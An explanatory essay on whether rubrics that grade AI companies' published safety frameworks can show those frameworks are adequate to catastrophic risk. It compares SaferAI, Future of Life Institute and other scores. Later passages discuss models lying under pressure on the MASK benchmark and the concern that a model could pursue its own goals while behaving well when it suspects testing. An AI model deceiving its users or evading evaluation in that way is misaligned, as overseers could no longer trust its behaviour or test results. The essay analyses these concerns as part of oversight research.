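# Can grading the process in an AI safety framework show that the framework is adequate to the risk?

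## What safety frameworks promise and what rubrics grade

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy for keeping catastrophic risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 10,000 people or cost society at least $100 billion, though they concede that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

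Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies committed to having one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation that proposed the idea, lists twelve companies with a published framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and a company can show that it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires one.

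### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks have four parts: identifying, assessing, mitigating and governing risk. Biological weapons are a convenient example for all four.

The company identifies the risk by writing a threat model, a description of how a model could lead to a catastrophe. In one of Meta's scenarios, which METR quotes, small groups of low or moderate skill reliably carry out complex laboratory protocols.

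Companies test their models against capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a company must have stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. When testing, a company must try to bring out everything a model can do, because a less thorough test would miss a threshold the model had crossed.

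Mitigation means technical or organisational safeguards that prevent or limit harm from a model. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft. Others limit what users can get out of it, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or by filtering its answers. Many frameworks tie the strength of the safeguard to the threshold. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes Google DeepMind's version in its evidence sheets. Google DeepMind's framework calls for one level of security, on a scale from the research organisation RAND, for a model that could help with weapons, and a higher level for a model that could automate AI research.

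Governance covers who makes decisions, who checks the decision-makers, and what happens if the safeguards are not ready in time. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the company's threat models, though the company's leadership can override it. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer.

METR counts how many of the same twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements. All twelve have measures for safe deployment, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. Nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. METR doesn't score the frameworks, but its tally is the simplest kind of grade, since it records whether a framework has a passage on each element.

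Outsiders have several reasons to go further and score the documents. Alaga and colleagues say companies should not "grade their own homework". They expect grading to expose weaknesses that companies can then fix, and they think public grades could push companies to compete on safety. Regulators may one day have to judge frameworks, and that skill takes time to build. Most of the public also cannot tell a good framework from a company's flattering account of a bad one.

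### Adequacy as a condition

A grader needs to know what a framework is supposed to achieve. *Risk tolerance* is the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company or a society will accept. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. A framework is *adequate* if following it would keep residual risk within the risk tolerance.

The condition is easy to write down. For any severity of harm *s*, let *T(s)* be the highest yearly probability of harm at least that bad that is acceptable. Let *R(s)* be the yearly probability of such harm when the company follows its framework in full. The framework is adequate if

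*R(s) ≤ T(s)* for every severity *s*.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give an example of a risk tolerance: less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. If a company adopted that tolerance and its safeguards left a 3% chance, its framework would be inadequate no matter how many committees had approved it. A framework that left a 0.5% chance would meet the tolerance for that size of harm, even if no committee had reviewed it.

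The words "if the company follows its framework" separate adequacy from compliance. A company can have an adequate framework and ignore it, so a grader who wants to know how safe the company is has to assess both.

Whether a company meets the condition also depends on whose tolerance is used. There is no common standard, and Alaga and colleagues note that each developer sets its own. A company with a lax tolerance could therefore meet the condition even if its risk is higher than the public would accept.

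In practice, safety frameworks often specify how severe a harm must be to count, but not what probability of it is acceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes alongside its main policy, refers to incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. xAI's policy refers to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. None of these passages, all taken from the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets, sets a probability, so there is no definite limit for the residual risk to stay below.

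A rubric is a fixed set of criteria, with a scoring scale, for grading frameworks. The criteria are mainly of two kinds. A company meets a *procedural criterion* when a step, rule, role or disclosure is present, whether or not it works. "The company involves external auditors" is procedural. A company can meet an *adequacy test* only with evidence that its safeguards are enough for the risk. For example, it could present experiments showing that a model resists 99.9% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its refusals), together with an argument that this rate keeps the risk within the tolerance. The experiments alone would not be enough, because 99.9% might be far too low if a single successful jailbreak could cause the harm.

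### How three rubrics are built

Alaga and colleagues propose seven criteria under three headings. Effectiveness concerns whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Adherence concerns whether the company will follow it, and assurance concerns whether third parties can confirm either point. The criteria are divided into 21 indicators, such as whether it is clear who is responsible for implementing the framework and whether the company tests the framework against worst cases. Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F. An A means any further improvement would be marginal and the effort is clearly in proportion to the stakes, while an F means almost every part needs work.

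The paper advises against a single overall grade because top marks elsewhere would not make up for an F on effectiveness. It suggests applying the rubric through a survey of experts, a Delphi study, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then grade again, or an audit, in which an independent party examines the company with access to non-public information. The choice of method makes a large difference. For example, one of the 21 indicators is whether safety staff have enough autonomy from the product team, which seems very hard to settle by reading the published policy. The paper grades only invented frameworks, as an illustration.

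SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the work of Stelling and colleagues, has graded real frameworks. Its rubric has 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions that match the usual parts of a framework. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%, where 0% means the framework never mentions the matter and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and SaferAI chose them as an aspiration, knowing that AI companies would fall well short. The rubric is document-level, meaning that graders apply it only to what a company has published, without access to its systems, staff or records. SaferAI also excluded model cards and research papers, so only the framework's own text counted.

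The Future of Life Institute grades whole companies, including their safety frameworks. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies with 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources, and added survey answers from five of the nine companies. Seven expert panellists then gave letter grades by domain, though not every panellist graded every domain. There were no fixed weights within a domain, so each panellist decided what mattered most. The institute averaged the panel's grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains, so a company's safety framework accounts for about a sixth of its overall grade. The institute borrowed SaferAI's indicator structure for the safety frameworks domain, but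 its own panel did the scoring.

Here are some criteria from each rubric, sorted by what it takes to meet them.

| Rubric | Procedural criteria | Closest to an adequacy test |
|---|---|---|
| Alaga and colleagues | It is clear who is responsible for implementing the framework; the company reviews and updates it | Experiments or case studies support the claim that the framework would keep risk acceptable |
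| Stelling and colleagues | Management has a risk committee that meets regularly; the company involves external auditors | Risk modelling shows that the safeguards required at each threshold keep residual risk below the tolerance |
| Future of Life Institute | The company has signed the EU code of practice; it publishes its whistleblowing policy | The company has a credible, detailed strategy against catastrophic and existential risks |

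Only SaferAI's rubric has weights that let us calculate how much each kind of criterion counts. Four of its 65 criteria come close to testing adequacy. The heaviest is the one in the table, which is worth 20% of a group worth 65% of a dimension worth 25%, or 3.25% of the total. The other three require proof that a company's security measures, its limits on misuse and its methods for showing that a system is safe reach the level the framework requires. They are worth 1.75%, 1.75% and 1.5%. Together the four make up a little over 8% of the score, so a company with no marks on them and full marks on everything else would still get about 92%.

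Even that 8% is too high, because a company can earn up to half marks on security measures for having a process to seek proof, even if it has no proof yet. The checklist for showing that a system is safe also calls for a defined process for collecting evidence, so it is closer to a procedural criterion than its title suggests.

Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators fit neither kind. Its current harms domain includes models' scores on public safety benchmarks, which measure results, so a company cannot earn a good score by writing a policy. But these results concern everyday failures, such as harmful answers to ordinary users, and are little help in judging whether the chance of a catastrophe is below any limit. Another indicator concerns human uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how far a model raises people's ability to do serious harm. A trial could produce the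 evidence that an adequacy test needs, but the company is graded on whether it runs such trials.

### One company, three grades

Before any of these gradings, a group at Cambridge and elsewhere did a quicker comparison of AI companies' safety policies with UK government guidance. The government published the guidance, which recommended 42 practices, on 27 October 2023, ahead of its AI Safety Summit. Six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. For *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, fifteen researchers gave each company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it maybe met and 0 for each it failed. At least two people checked every score. A perfect result was 84 points.

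Anthropic scored highest with 82%, which the reviewers counted as a B. Google DeepMind and Microsoft got 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Much of the scoring was procedural. Anthropic did especially well on "responsible capability scaling" because it was the only company that had published a policy on it. It lost points on data audits, partly because it seemed to have misread the government's question. All six companies were credited with conducting research to advance AI safety, and the reviewers suspected that the wording of this practice was too vague to distinguish between them.

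Anthropic came first in each of these gradings of real companies, but its marks were very different. It got 82% in the Cambridge review, a C+ from the Future of Life Institute, and 34% from Stelling and colleagues, which would be an F on the Cambridge scale.

The graders looked at different material at different dates, so these figures don't establish a decline. The Cambridge group scored Anthropic's answers to a government request in October 2023, which were spread over several web pages. SaferAI scored a single document, version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The institute's panel had version 3.2 of that policy to consider, along with the compliance framework, test results, lawsuits, military contracts and much else up to June 2026. Some of the gap between the marks must come from real changes in what Anthropic wrote and did, but the three figures don't show how much.

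Still, scores clearly depend heavily on the rubric. One that gives half marks for "maybe" will produce higher totals than one that gives 25% for partial treatment, and a list of practices that a government thought current companies should follow is an easier standard to meet than the nuclear industry's practices. The institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators, along with later documents and its own judgment of what mattered, and gave Anthropic a B- for its frameworks. The order of companies can change too. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

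None of the marks measures risk. Anthropic's score of 34% is a weighted average of judgements about a text, so it does not mean that the company has removed a third of the danger. If the score later rose to 68%, that would not show that the company had removed twice as much.

People who accept these numbers disagree about what to conclude from them. Some think good process is evidence of adequacy, because a company that states its thresholds, tests for them and lets outsiders check is more likely to have safeguards that work. Critics answer that the rubrics grade paperwork, and that a high mark mainly shows that a company writes good policies. Others would keep the rubrics but reserve some marks for companies with evidence that their safeguards are sufficient. The most sceptical think that grading a document cannot show adequacy under any criteria, because the evidence is in systems and records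 that the graders never see.

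## The case that process criteria are evidence of adequacy

The case for procedural grading rests on the claim that a framework with the right steps, rules and disclosures is more likely to be adequate than one without them. Four arguments support this claim, and most of the data comes from SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks.

### Steps an adequate framework needs

The most direct argument is that some steps are necessary for a framework to be adequate. Suppose a company's framework never calls for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The company might have excellent filters ready, but it would never learn when it needed them by following the framework. This omission counts against the framework no matter how good the rest is, and a grader can spot it by reading the document alone.

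Very few steps are necessary in the strict sense that every framework without them leaves residual risk above the tolerance. A company that never looks for unknown risks might happen to have none. Another could skip capability tests if it treated every model as dangerous from the start, though this would be very expensive. The argument therefore works better as a claim that adequate frameworks nearly always include the step, while inadequate ones often don't.

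A company could keep its risk below any limit society would accept without stating a risk tolerance. But neither the company nor anyone else could then tell whether its safeguards were strong enough, so it needs a stated tolerance to show that its framework is adequate.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check whether a company keeps its commitments only if the company has stated them. xAI committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. Stelling and colleagues could point to a broken commitment because xAI had put it in writing.

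The wording of a commitment matters too, because a company can't really break a promise that it "may" do something. In February 2025 xAI committed to having external teams attack its safeguards to look for weaknesses. By August it said only that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind made a similar change to its policy on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. An earlier version said the company "will" update them, and the later one says it "may". SaferAI lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria.

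Published thresholds also make it harder for a company to choose its standard after seeing a model's results. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, no longer had them. The sequence doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4, but outsiders could notice it only because the draft was public.

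The weight this argument deserves depends on what frameworks are for. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may use its framework to experiment and learn, and that loose wording could then be sensible because nobody yet knows which practices work best. But holding companies to account requires firm commitments. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to experimentation than to accountability. That is awkward for laws such as California's SB 53, which relies on companies' own stated commitments and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

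A checkable promise can still be too weak. The argument is that checkability is a necessary first step, and that a promise to act "as appropriate" is too vague to check.

### Too few catastrophes to count

Grading companies on how much harm their models cause would be simpler than grading their processes. This is possible for everyday harms, but catastrophes are too rare.

A decade without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that a company is safe. If one company has a 3% chance of catastrophe each year and another has a 0.5% chance, the riskier company has a 74% chance of getting through ten years without one, and the safer company has a 95% chance. A clean decade is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely for the safer company.

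To rule out a yearly risk of 1% or more with 95% confidence, graders would need about 300 company-years without a catastrophe. Twelve companies would take 25 years to accumulate that many, assuming every company has the same constant risk. The oldest safety framework is little more than three years old, and companies replace their models far more often than every three years. Graders could learn from this record that a framework was inadequate only after the catastrophe it was meant to prevent had happened.

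This is a good reason to grade something that graders can observe before a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that they should grade process. Experiments on the safeguards themselves would also be available beforehand.

### Criteria from older industries

SaferAI took its criteria from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, which adapts for AI the practices of industries that have managed grave risks for decades. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI argues that the literature on managing risk is already mature, so AI companies can build on it.

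The central idea they borrow is a chain from the risk tolerance to the safeguards. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses *key risk indicators*, which are measurable proxies for the level of risk. For AI, these are mostly capability test results. It also chooses *key control indicators*, which are measurable proxies for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed. Each risk threshold has a matching control threshold. For example, a company might decide that once a model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory protocol, the safeguards must keep the jailbreak success rate below 1%.

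The company then has to use risk modelling to show that a model at the first threshold with safeguards at the second would stay within the tolerance. Risk modelling traces step by step how a model could lead to harm and estimates the probability and severity of each scenario. If the company can't get its safeguards to the required level, it pauses development until it can.

The governance criteria come from banking, aviation and nuclear power, which have long used board risk committees, dedicated risk officers and internal auditors. These separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it, so that commercial pressure is less likely to determine the decision.

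Defenders of process can fairly say that industries where mistakes kill people have used these practices for decades, so an AI company that omits them ought to explain why. Long use doesn't establish whether the practices reduced harm in those industries, which is an empirical question. Stelling and colleagues also warn that managing AI risk well may require approaches that do not yet exist.

### SaferAI's scores

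SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. One researcher first scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The team read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining its scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can look up the reason. SaferAI left out six other companies that had committed to publishing a framework but had not done so.

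Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second at 33%, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, came third at 24%. SaferAI discloses that it had helped write G42's framework.

| Dimension | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Score from adopting peers' best practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
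| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

SaferAI calculated the last column by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and combining these scores using the usual weights. A company could score this 54%, triple the median, by copying provisions that other companies have already published. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company that is not among the most advanced developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). This may be partly because a company with less capable models can promise more, as it is less likely to have to keep its promises.

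A company that copied the best existing practices would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Mature governance practices therefore exist, but most companies haven't adopted them. For risk analysis, Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods themselves may be missing. If so, part of the low score reflects the state of the field more than any one company's negligence.

Some of the individual results are very low:

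- Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on having an internal process to find unknown risks, and the other three scored 10%. Amazon, for instance, mentions that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses, might turn up new risks, but doesn't set out a process for finding them. OpenAI did have one in an early version of its framework, with a workstream for identifying and adding new categories of risk.
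- Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Meta did best with 22%, because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, but it got only 10% for attaching probabilities to them. All twelve scored 0% for a tolerance that gives both severity and probability in numbers.
- The median score for measures against loss of control, where a model escapes its developer's direction, was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.
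- Only G42 had a dedicated risk committee at management level. Eight companies scored 0% on having an executive risk officer.
- No company promised to let external evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Companies did better at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on that criterion. Anthropic received the only perfect mark in the study, for stating how often it evaluates its models in terms of both elapsed time and computing power.

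Very little of any company's score came from evidence that its safeguards work. The four criteria closest to adequacy tests, worth a little over 8 points in all, contributed about 1.4 of Anthropic's 34 points and 2.4 of OpenAI's 33. The scores almost entirely measure process, so the study is a fair test of how much a grader can learn from process alone.

Companies also scored poorly in earlier rounds of SaferAI's ratings. Its first system, in 2024, also covered model cards and research papers. It marked companies out of 5, with marks above 4 counting as strong, and no company came close to that. When SaferAI published ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even companies that emphasise safety, such as Anthropic, were far from having strong practices.

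Anthropic's score of 34% is now out of date. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, and four further versions up to 8 July. GovAI, a research organisation, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, though Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change. SaferAI had given the earlier policy 50% on halting development. Losing all of those marks would lower Anthropic's total by less than 2 points, so a major change of policy could barely affect the overall score.

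Some of the gaps that SaferAI found remain. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that updated frameworks sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions.

### What a low score means

Stelling and colleagues interpret a low score to mean that "the Framework, taken at face value, likely describes inadequate risk management". Taking a framework at face value means assuming the company does what the document says and nothing more. For example, a company that did only what the startup Magic's framework requires would not look for unknown risks and would have no management risk committee or executive risk officer. If older industries are right that such practices matter, this company would be managing its risks badly.

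The assumption is unfair to a company that does more than it publishes. SaferAI replies that it chose practices it thinks companies ought to document, so omitting one is itself a failing. That seems right for judging whether the framework is adequate, because adequacy concerns what would happen if the company followed the document. The omission is much weaker evidence about whether the company is safe.

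The study does not make the matching claim that a high score indicates adequate risk management. Its criteria couldn't support that claim, because they record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

It also sets no score at which a framework becomes adequate, and the total is a poor guide to whether anything necessary is missing. Looking for unknown risks before a model's release accounts for 5% of the marks, and so does oversight by the board and other governing bodies. A framework that left out either one could still score 95%, and the total would not show which was missing. Alaga and colleagues don't weight their criteria, and they list this as a limitation of their rubric because the criteria are unlikely to be equally important. If the argument from necessary steps is sound, graders should focus mostly on individual gaps and be somewhat wary of the overall score.

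### How much a missing step tells us

A worked example shows how strong this kind of evidence could be. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that 10% of frameworks are adequate. Some feature, perhaps a requirement to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, appears in 95% of adequate frameworks and 50% of inadequate ones. Out of 1,000 frameworks we would then expect:

| | Adequate | Inadequate | Chance that such a framework is adequate |
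|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 95 | 450 | 95 out of 545, about 17% |
| Lacks the feature | 5 | 450 | 5 out of 455, about 1% |

A grader who starts with a 10% estimate that the framework is adequate should lower it to about 1% if the feature is missing. If the feature is present, the estimate should rise only to about 17%, so the framework is still probably inadequate.

These changes look about equal in percentage points only because the chance of adequacy was low to begin with. Finding the feature multiplies the odds of adequacy by 1.9 (95% divided by 50%), while finding it missing divides them by 10 (50% divided by 5%). If half of all frameworks were adequate, finding the feature would raise the chance from 50% to 66%, and finding it missing would lower it to 9%.

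Process criteria can be stronger evidence of inadequacy than of adequacy, so they are most useful for ruling frameworks out. Meeting a criterion does raise the chance that a framework is adequate, as defenders of process first claimed, but this gives little support for treating a good grade as proof of adequacy.

In the example, about 55% of frameworks have the feature, which is realistic because it is close to the seven in twelve that METR counted. But METR's count covers all frameworks together, and nobody can divide it between adequate and inadequate frameworks without already knowing which ones are adequate. The 95% and 50% figures are therefore guesses, and the conclusion is only as reliable as those guesses.

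### When the asymmetry fails

A feature's absence changes the odds of adequacy by a larger factor than its presence does if the feature is more common among adequate frameworks and the percentages of adequate and inadequate frameworks that have it add up to more than 100. In the example they add up to 145, so the feature's absence is stronger evidence than its presence.

The rule reverses for a feature that inadequate frameworks rarely have. Suppose 40% of adequate frameworks have it and 2% of inadequate ones do. If the chance of adequacy again starts at 10%, finding the feature raises it to 69%, while not finding it lowers it only to 6%. Few procedural criteria are likely to be this rare among inadequate frameworks, because a company can usually write down a step whether or not its safeguards work. Strong experimental evidence about the safeguards would be a better candidate.

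The absence of a feature is also weak evidence of inadequacy when a company can reach the same end by another route. If 60% of adequate frameworks have a feature and 50% of inadequate ones do, its absence lowers the chance that a framework is adequate only from 10% to about 8%. SaferAI allows for this on some criteria, for instance by giving a company full marks if outsiders carry out rigorous evaluations that it doesn't do itself. A company whose models couldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe might also do without most of the 65 practices and still be within any reasonable risk tolerance, so a low score for a small developer may be weak evidence of danger.

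Some companies also follow practices that they don't write down. Suppose the percentages in the original example describe what companies actually do, and a quarter of those with the practice leave it out of their frameworks. Not finding the practice in a framework would then lower the chance of adequate risk management to about 5%, rather than 1%, while finding it would still raise the chance to 17%.

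Graders can also be wrong that a feature is missing. METR lists nine companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, whose frameworks cover how often to evaluate models. SaferAI gave those three 0% on evaluation frequency. The two groups may have read different versions, and SaferAI wanted a regular schedule while METR counted any relevant passage, but a reader who saw only the zero would probably conclude too much from it. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own criteria are hard to measure objectively, which could make scores inconsistent. And a criterion can't separate good frameworks from bad if every framework meets it, and all twelve in METR's count have some form of accountability.

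Defenders of process can also reply that a rubric contains many criteria and weak evidence adds up. Four features like the one in the original example would raise the chance of adequacy from 10% to 59% if they were independent, meaning that among adequate frameworks, and likewise among inadequate ones, those with one feature were no more likely to have the others. Ten would raise it to nearly 99%. This would be a strong argument for long rubrics, but the independence is doubtful. The same people usually write the whole document, often working from the same published guidance, and a company that is good at describing its risk committee is probably good at describing its audits too. If the four features always appeared together, a grader who found all four would learn no more than from finding one, and the chance of adequacy would stay at 17%.

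## The case that rubrics grade paperwork

The calculations above treat each feature of a framework as either present or absent. Critics object that the rubrics do much the same, because a company can have a threshold, a committee and an auditor that are all useless. They describe three ways weak safeguards could get a good mark. Graders may credit a commitment without judging whether it is any good, average a weak area with stronger ones, or ask only about dangers that somebody has already listed.

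### Credit for having a process

The first problem, which Stelling and colleagues list among their study's limitations, is that their criteria check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds but set them so high that its models become dangerous before reaching one. It could also score well for promising outside audits, then hire auditors without the expertise or independence to find anything wrong. The graders couldn't detect either flaw, because judging quality would require internal documents and data on how the safeguards perform.

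SaferAI measures slightly more than "presence", since more detailed descriptions earn more marks. But a detailed description of a safeguard is not evidence that it works. Amazon got the highest score, 74%, for protecting its models from theft, largely because it spends nearly three pages describing its security, including its encryption standards. For safeguards against misuse, SaferAI gives 60% of the marks for defining the measures precisely and 40% for proof that they meet the company's own threshold. A company could therefore get 60% by defining its filters perfectly, even if it never tested them.

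Anthropic's policy promised a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had written the required reports and sent them to the right people without asking whether the safeguards they described would work. SaferAI noted the restriction and still gave Anthropic 75% for involving external auditors.

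### xAI's honesty threshold

Numbers are usually better than vague wording, but a company can choose a number badly. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) required a model's dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK to be below 1 in 2 before deployment. This was the only numerical condition xAI set for loss of control.

MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In one test, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the model, without the role, whether anyone can see living mammoths there. If the two answers differ, its answer to the tourist counts as a lie.

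The condition is specific, measurable and applied before release, so it has most of what a procedural criterion could require. But xAI gave no reason for the figure, and a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argues in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) that the limit is even looser than it sounds, because a model that doesn't lie may have refused or evaded the question instead. Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

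Stein-Perlman's more serious objection is that MASK tests the wrong thing. It measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it towards a particular answer. The main worry about loss of control is a model that pursues goals of its own and behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Such a model could get a perfect score on MASK, so lowering the limit to 1 in 100 wouldn't solve the problem. xAI acknowledged in the same framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

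xAI's condition for misuse had a similar weakness. A model could be deployed if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but xAI didn't specify whether this included attempts to get round the safeguards. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried twenty rewordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one.

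An earlier version, xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), gave outsiders a little more information. For a test of practical virology, it had a placeholder limit of "X% (e.g. 15%)" and listed reference scores of 22.1% for expert virologists and 35.4% for the best language models of the time. Readers could therefore see that the example limit was below the experts' score and that existing models already scored well above it.

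xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept the honesty threshold at 1 in 2 and still didn't explain the figure. In April 2026, xAI was still using a modified version of MASK to measure deception, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). But xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains neither the honesty threshold nor the 1 in 20 limit. xAI now promises to proceed only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", but doesn't say what level of risk is acceptable.

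The June version has much more procedure than the one SaferAI graded. xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year, lists events that may trigger further tests, and says that it models each risk and estimates its probability and severity. SaferAI had given xAI 0% for how often it evaluates its models, so the new schedule alone would probably earn some marks. xAI's score could plausibly rise on several criteria even though the company has removed its only two numerical conditions for release. Those conditions were poor, but outsiders could check them, and did when xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

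SaferAI did not give xAI much credit for its numbers. It scored the company 10% for numerical risk thresholds and 0% for numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, even though the framework contained the 1 in 20 limit. xAI's overall score was 16%. The honesty threshold is therefore better evidence that a company can easily satisfy a simple criterion than that SaferAI was fooled by one.

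### How averages hide weak safeguards

That 16% is the average of four equally weighted scores. xAI got 22% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis, 5% for risk treatment and 16% for governance:

(22 + 21 + 5 + 16) / 4 = 16.

Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the monitoring of whether they keep working. xAI got 0% for its measures against theft because it said it had "appropriate" security without describing it. xAI and Nvidia both scored 16% overall, but Nvidia scored 14% for risk treatment, nearly three times xAI's score. A reader who saw only the totals would think the two frameworks were equally good.

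The weights produce some odd results lower down too. xAI scored 58% for risk culture, which includes a serious tone from its leadership, a possible staff survey and protection for whistleblowers. This added about 1.5 points to its total, more than the roughly 1.2 points from all its safeguards and monitoring together.

Averaging does little harm when every score is low, because nobody would mistake 16% for a pass. It would matter more if companies improved everything except their safeguards. A company that scored 90% for risk identification, risk analysis and governance but 10% for risk treatment would average 70%. That is more than double the best score SaferAI has given under this rubric, even though the company would have almost no protection against the risks it had identified.

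One alternative is to grade each company by its lowest score. The invented company would then get 10%. Here is how the rule would change some of the real results:

| Company | Average | Lowest score | Weakest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Risk analysis |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | Risk analysis |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | Risk identification |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | Governance |
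| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | Risk identification |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | Risk treatment |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | Risk analysis |
| Invented company | 70% | 10% | Risk treatment |

OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, and xAI would fall level with Cohere, which has the lowest average of the twelve.

The lowest-score rule makes sense if a framework is only as strong as its weakest dimension. A risk committee can't stop a user from getting weapons instructions out of a model that has no filters, and good filters are little help against a danger the company never identified. Averaging makes more sense where strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Good governance deserves some credit because it might lead a company to fix its safeguards next year, but it doesn't make this year's model safer.

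If a company's grade is its lowest dimension score, a single harsh judgement could decide it, and the result depends heavily on how the graders group their criteria. If SaferAI took the lowest of its 65 criteria instead of the lowest of its four dimensions, all twelve companies would get 0%, because none scored anything for allowing outside evaluators to publish freely. The rule also does nothing about thresholds set too high or auditors who miss things, and a company could have both problems while scoring 90% in every dimension. It would probably be best to print the lowest score next to the average. SaferAI already publishes all four dimension scores, so readers can find the lowest themselves.

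### Dangers that nobody has listed

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) makes the third criticism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The essay examines frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but focuses on Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's because the authors thought these were stronger. At least four of the five companies have since revised their frameworks.

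The authors think a framework should help a company to estimate the total risk it is imposing on society, and to stop if that risk is greater than the expected benefits. They want companies to try to answer four questions:

- How likely is it that a model will gain a dangerous ability that nobody at the company thought of?
- How likely is it that a model will gain a dangerous ability without the company detecting it?
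- How likely is it that the company won't have adequate safeguards?
- How much risk is left once every available safeguard is in place?

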